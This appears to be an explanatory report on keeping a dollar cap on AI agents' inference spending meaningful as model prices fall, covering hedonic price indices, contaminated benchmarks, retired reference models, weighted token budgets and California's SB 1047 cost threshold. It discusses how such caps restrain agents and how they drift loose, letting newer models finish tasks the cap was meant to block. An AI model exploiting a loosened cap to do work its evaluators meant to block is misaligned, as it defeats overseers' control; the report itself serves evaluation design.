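The cheapest match seems the better guide for a user with an open-choice cap, who can always pick the best bargain. The choice made less difference in Zhu's data than one might expect, since both cheapest-match estimates fall within the hedonic range. But the estimate for the more capable models is fragile. Only seven models were above that level in January 2025, and when Zhu allowed for uncertainty in the capability scores, the yearly fall ranged from 0.22 to 1.45. The restated cap could then be anywhere from $7.19 to $1.14.

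The cap also depends on the ratio of input to output tokens. With ten parts input to one part output, which is closer to how agents work, the hedonic index fell by 0.57 a year, and the cap becomes $4.25. With equal parts, it fell by 0.44, and the cap becomes $5.17. Neither figure includes cached input.

Zhu's index gives every model the same weight, regardless of how many people use it. For 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter, Zhu calculated a separate hedonic index for 2025. It fell about 7-fold (1.94 in logs) without weights and about 22-fold (3.07 in logs) when popular models counted for more. Both falls are far steeper than the main index's. But the intervals are wide, and the records cover one marketplace for one year, so the results give only a rough idea of how much faster prices might fall for the models people use.

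Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which matters more for a cap. This index multiplies each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. One version rose by 0.31 a year, another rose by 0.79 and a third fell by 0.48, but all the intervals include zero. The data therefore neither establish nor rule out a fall in the price of a completed task.

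The index's main weakness is that Artificial Analysis had measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply the same counts to every earlier month, so the index doesn't reflect changes in how many tokens a model needs. It also covers only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some level of performance, so it is unsuitable for checking their 13-fold rate.

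### Six suspect benchmarks

A hedonic index is only as accurate as its measure of capability. To check for contamination from leaked test questions, Zhu looked for benchmarks on which models from different years scored differently even when their overall capability was the same. Nine of the ten anchor benchmarks had enough data for this test, and six of those nine failed.

Removing the six barely changed the model rankings. The rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.998, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the measured price decline was considerably slower under two of Zhu's three ways of handling uncertainty in the capability scores.

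The point estimate, the simplest method, treats each capability score as exact. Regression calibration pulls the least certain scores toward the average for models that went on sale in the same month. Zhu's main method, plausible values, draws 20 possible scores for each model and combines the results. This method tends to understate the link between capability and price. The table gives the restated cap under each method.

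| Treatment of uncertainty | $10 cap, all ten anchors | $10 cap, six removed | Drop in the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | $4.65 | $6.00 | 0.17 |
| Regression calibration | $3.25 | $5.92 | 0.40 |
| Point estimate | $2.63 | $5.66 | 0.51 |

The index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. At the point estimate, the average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the six benchmarks. But one extra standard deviation went with a price 2.7 times as high when all ten anchors were used, and only 1.6 times as high without the six. Without them, the same improvement was therefore worth much less in dollars, and the index fell more slowly.

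Under plausible values, the interval for the drop of 0.17 runs from −0.32 to 0.67, so the drop doesn't establish a real change. Zhu doesn't know which of the three treatments is correct. The failed tests don't prove contamination, because models from different years also differ in other ways. Two evaluators could rank every model in the same order and still have caps that differ by a factor of two.

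If contamination is the cause, the cap with all ten anchors is too tight. The newer models would be less capable than their scores suggest, so the price of good performance would have fallen more slowly than the index shows. For an evaluator who wants to restrain an agent, that is the less dangerous error, but it could make the agent fail tasks the cap was meant to cover.

### When the reference model retires

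Companies withdraw old models, sometimes within months, and a cap tied to a withdrawn model has no current price. The evaluator could freeze the last price, but then the cap would stay at the same dollar amount and allow more inference as other models become cheaper.

Another option is to switch to a successor model. Statisticians usually link two products so that the index doesn't jump on the day of the switch, but for AI models this can hide most of the price fall. Suppose the evaluator in the GPT-3 example had switched to GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023. With such a link, the cap would stay at $3.33 that day and then follow the new model's price. But the new model cost a tenth as much per token, so $3.33 would pay for 1.67 million tokens instead of 167,000.

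Alternatively, the evaluator could lower the cap to 33 cents, in proportion to the two list prices. This keeps the number of tokens the same but ignores the new model's higher score. It would also double the cap if the successor costs twice as much per token because it is better, even though a cheaper model may already match the old one.

The cheapest-match method still works after the reference model becomes unavailable, as long as the model's score remains on record and the test remains usable. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure coding ability, and Zhu found that three benchmarks became so easy during the study that the best models scored within five points of the maximum. An easy test can still identify models that match a weak reference model, provided its questions haven't leaked into training data.

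A hedonic index handles model retirements best, because models can enter and leave each month. It still needs the old benchmark results to connect early models with later ones, and nobody can replace those results once the models are gone. The models' own developers reported 40% of the results on Zhu's ten anchor benchmarks, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks.

### Who sets the reference price

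Sellers set their models' list prices and change them for their own reasons. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks. A cap tied to one of their models would have fallen or stayed the same depending on how that company chose to compete.

This could become a conflict of interest if the rule restrains the company's own agents. The company could raise its list price and give every customer a private discount, which would raise the cap without charging anyone more. Zhu's index is harder to move because no single model has much weight, but it also relies on list prices. If private discounts grew over the period, the prices customers actually paid fell faster than the index, and a restated cap would still be too high for customers who get the discounts.

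An independent index can also change after publication. Zhu's first version reported a fall of 0.73 a year up to August 2026, which would have reduced the $10 cap to $3.15. The August prices came from live pages, while all the earlier ones came from archived pages. Among 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero, so the apparent drop in August came from the change of source. Zhu ended the revised index in July, which gives a cap of $4.65. An agent under the first version's cap would have had about a third less to spend than under the revised one.

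Epoch AI also changed the method behind its capability index in November 2026 to give better estimates of uncertainty. A change like this could alter a cap tied to the index even when no price has changed. An evaluator can avoid surprises by specifying which edition of the index the cap uses and when revisions take effect. Old test results should keep the cap that applied when the tests took place.

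Another problem is delay, since Zhu's revised figures for July came out in November. If prices fall by 0.51 a year in logs, a cap that is four months out of date is about 19% too high. If they fall 13-fold a year, the cap is more than twice as high as it should be.

Government statistics offices are more independent than AI companies, but their usual methods may miss most of the fall in prices. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks software in its consumer price index with matched models and no hedonic adjustment. The same approach to AI models would have lowered the $10 cap only to about $9. Other economists have proposed using benchmark scores to adjust official software prices, but this would raise the same questions about contaminated tests.

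Zhu recommends that an index publish its full range of estimates, but a meter can only stop an agent at a single figure, so somebody still has to choose one between $2.63 and $6.00. That person would choose a figure near the bottom if they mainly want to restrain the agent, or near the top if they mainly want tasks finished.

### Weighted token budgets

Some evaluators avoid the choice of a price index by not using dollars at all. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, gave each agent ten hours and a budget of 5 million weighted tokens. They counted usage as

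new input + cached input / 10 + 2 × output,

and stopped the run when either limit ran out. Agents could check how much they had left at any time. The weights roughly follow the usual price differences, but they stay the same for every model and every date.

The agents had to process millions of items, for example by judging how well products matched shoppers' searches. The same allowance cost much more with some models than with others. The table gives the average cost per run for five of the ten models and their average performance on three tasks. A score of 0 is no better than giving uninformative answers, and 1 is perfect.

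| Model | Average cost per run | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.22 | 0.050 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | $0.81 | 0.387 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $4.44 | 0.316 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.73 | 0.061 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $29.02 | 0.421 |

The most expensive model cost about 130 times as much as the cheapest, although some runs may not have used all their tokens. A $10 cap would not have affected an average run with GLM 5.3 Flash but would have cut off Opus 5 at about a third of its usual spending. The token budget let both models use the same number of tokens, and a price cut by either company wouldn't change the test conditions.

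The weights don't exactly match any real price list. At the Claude Sonnet 5.5 prices in the Inspect manual, for instance, 5 million weighted tokens cost $10 if they are all new input, $25 if all output and $5 if all cached input. An agent that writes a lot can therefore spend more money under the same token budget than one that mostly rereads cached input, so the evaluator can't predict the bill from the budget.

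A fixed token budget also doesn't determine how much work gets done. In this test, agents could write a program or train a small model to process all the items without using more tokens. On the shopping task, Opus 5 did this for $26.28, while asking Opus 5 about every product separately would have cost an estimated $17,273. The cheaper method kept about 82% of the quality.

### Indices of what customers pay

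A cap could also follow what customers actually pay for tokens. The Innermost Loop's *The First Frontier AI Token Price Index* describes the Ornn Token Price Indices, which give one daily figure for Anthropic and one for OpenAI. The company Ornn calculates each figure by dividing the total dollars customers paid by the total tokens they bought. The newsletter's author co-founded Ornn and has a financial interest in it, so the claim that the indices give the market a single honest price deserves some caution.

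This kind of average reflects discounts that list prices leave out, but it changes when customers switch models. Suppose customers buy 90 million tokens of a basic model at $1 per million and 10 million tokens of an advanced one at $10 per million. The average price is $1.90 per million. If they later buy 50 million tokens of each, the average rises to $5.50, although neither price has changed. A $10 cap tied to the average would rise to almost $29.

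The Innermost Loop itself distinguishes what a token costs from what it buys. It expects the index to hold up as long as customers keep moving to better models, even while any given level of performance gets cheaper. The index is therefore useful to investors who want to know whether AI companies can keep their revenue per token, but it could easily move in the wrong direction for a cap meant to hold an agent's work constant.

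Ramp's average for American businesses has the same limitation. A $10 cap tied to it would have dropped to $5.91 between March and September 2026, partly because customers chose cheaper models.

### California's cost test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have placed safety duties on developers of a "covered model", meaning one whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The dollar amount was a threshold for regulating training rather than a cap on inference, but lawmakers faced the same problem of keeping it meaningful as prices changed.

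The bill required the developer to calculate that cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A company with its own cheap data centre therefore could not escape the rules by reporting a low internal cost. But the bill named no published index of cloud prices to check the developer's assessment against.

A separate clause adjusted the $100 million for inflation every year from 2026, using California's consumer price index. That index has the advantage of being published by a state department, and AI companies have no control over it. But it tracks the general cost of living, which tends to rise, while computing tends to get cheaper.

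The two changes add up. The table follows a training run that cost exactly $100 million at the start. For illustration, it assumes general inflation of 3% a year and computing that gets 30% cheaper each year, roughly the hardware rate that Gundlach and colleagues used.

| Years later | Threshold after inflation | Cost of the same run | Computing needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.0 million | $100.0 million | 1.0 times the original |
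| 1 | $103.0 million | $70.0 million | 1.5 times |
| 2 | $106.1 million | $49.0 million | 2.2 times |
| 3 | $109.3 million | $34.3 million | 3.2 times |

After three years, a developer could use more than three times as much computing before the cost test applied. Most of the increase comes from cheaper computing. Without the inflation clause, the multiple would still be 2.9, so the clause makes the problem slightly worse.

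Because a model had to pass both tests, cheaper computing could only reduce the number of covered models. In the LessWrong post *SB 1047 is weakened*, a critic of an earlier draft objected that the two tests were joined by "and" rather than "or". From 2027 a state agency would have set the number of operations, but lowering it wouldn't have extended the bill to models that cost less than $100 million to train.

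The newest models would probably have stayed above the threshold. Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* suggests that training costs for leading models have risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. But later models that match their ability at lower cost would have fallen below the threshold.

Inflation indexing makes sense if the aim is to exempt developers with small budgets. A company that can spend $109 million after three years of inflation is about as rich as one that could spend $100 million at the start. Indexing doesn't work if the dollar amount is meant to identify models above some level of capability.

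Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and Foley & Lardner (2024) report that he had concerns about which models it covered. A later bill, SB 53, combines a computing threshold with a threshold for the developer's revenue. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the revenue threshold for large developers rose from $100 million to $500 million.

The same kind of inflation clause would loosen a cap on an AI task. With 3% annual inflation, a $10 cap set in January 2025 would rise to $10.45 by July 2026. On Zhu's main estimate, $4.65 would then buy what $10 bought in January 2025, so the adjusted cap would buy 2.2 times as much as the original. If cost per task fell 13-fold a year, it would buy 49 times as much.

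### Work with no earlier price

Fleetwood could look up the price of corn in both the fifteenth century and his own time. A price index for AI has no starting price for a task that no model could do when the evaluator set the cap. Replying to Ord, Denain of Epoch AI agrees that spending more on inference is often efficient, but only "for tasks that models can solve at all".

A hedonic index estimates the missing price by assuming that the relationship between price and capability among the models on sale also holds for more capable ones. With β at 0.56, for example, it estimates that a model two standard deviations above the best one available would have cost about three times as much. But nobody could have bought that model at any price, and three times as many tokens from the best available model might not have solved the same problems.

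If a perfect index turned the $10 cap into exactly $4.65, the new cap would pay for the same amount of any work that the reference model could do. But UK AISI's tests suggest that a newer model may also finish tasks that the old one would have failed even with $10,000. If one of those tasks now costs $3, the restated cap allows it. To block it, the evaluator would have to find out what the task costs with the newest model and set the cap below that, even if this left the agent too little money for some of its older work.
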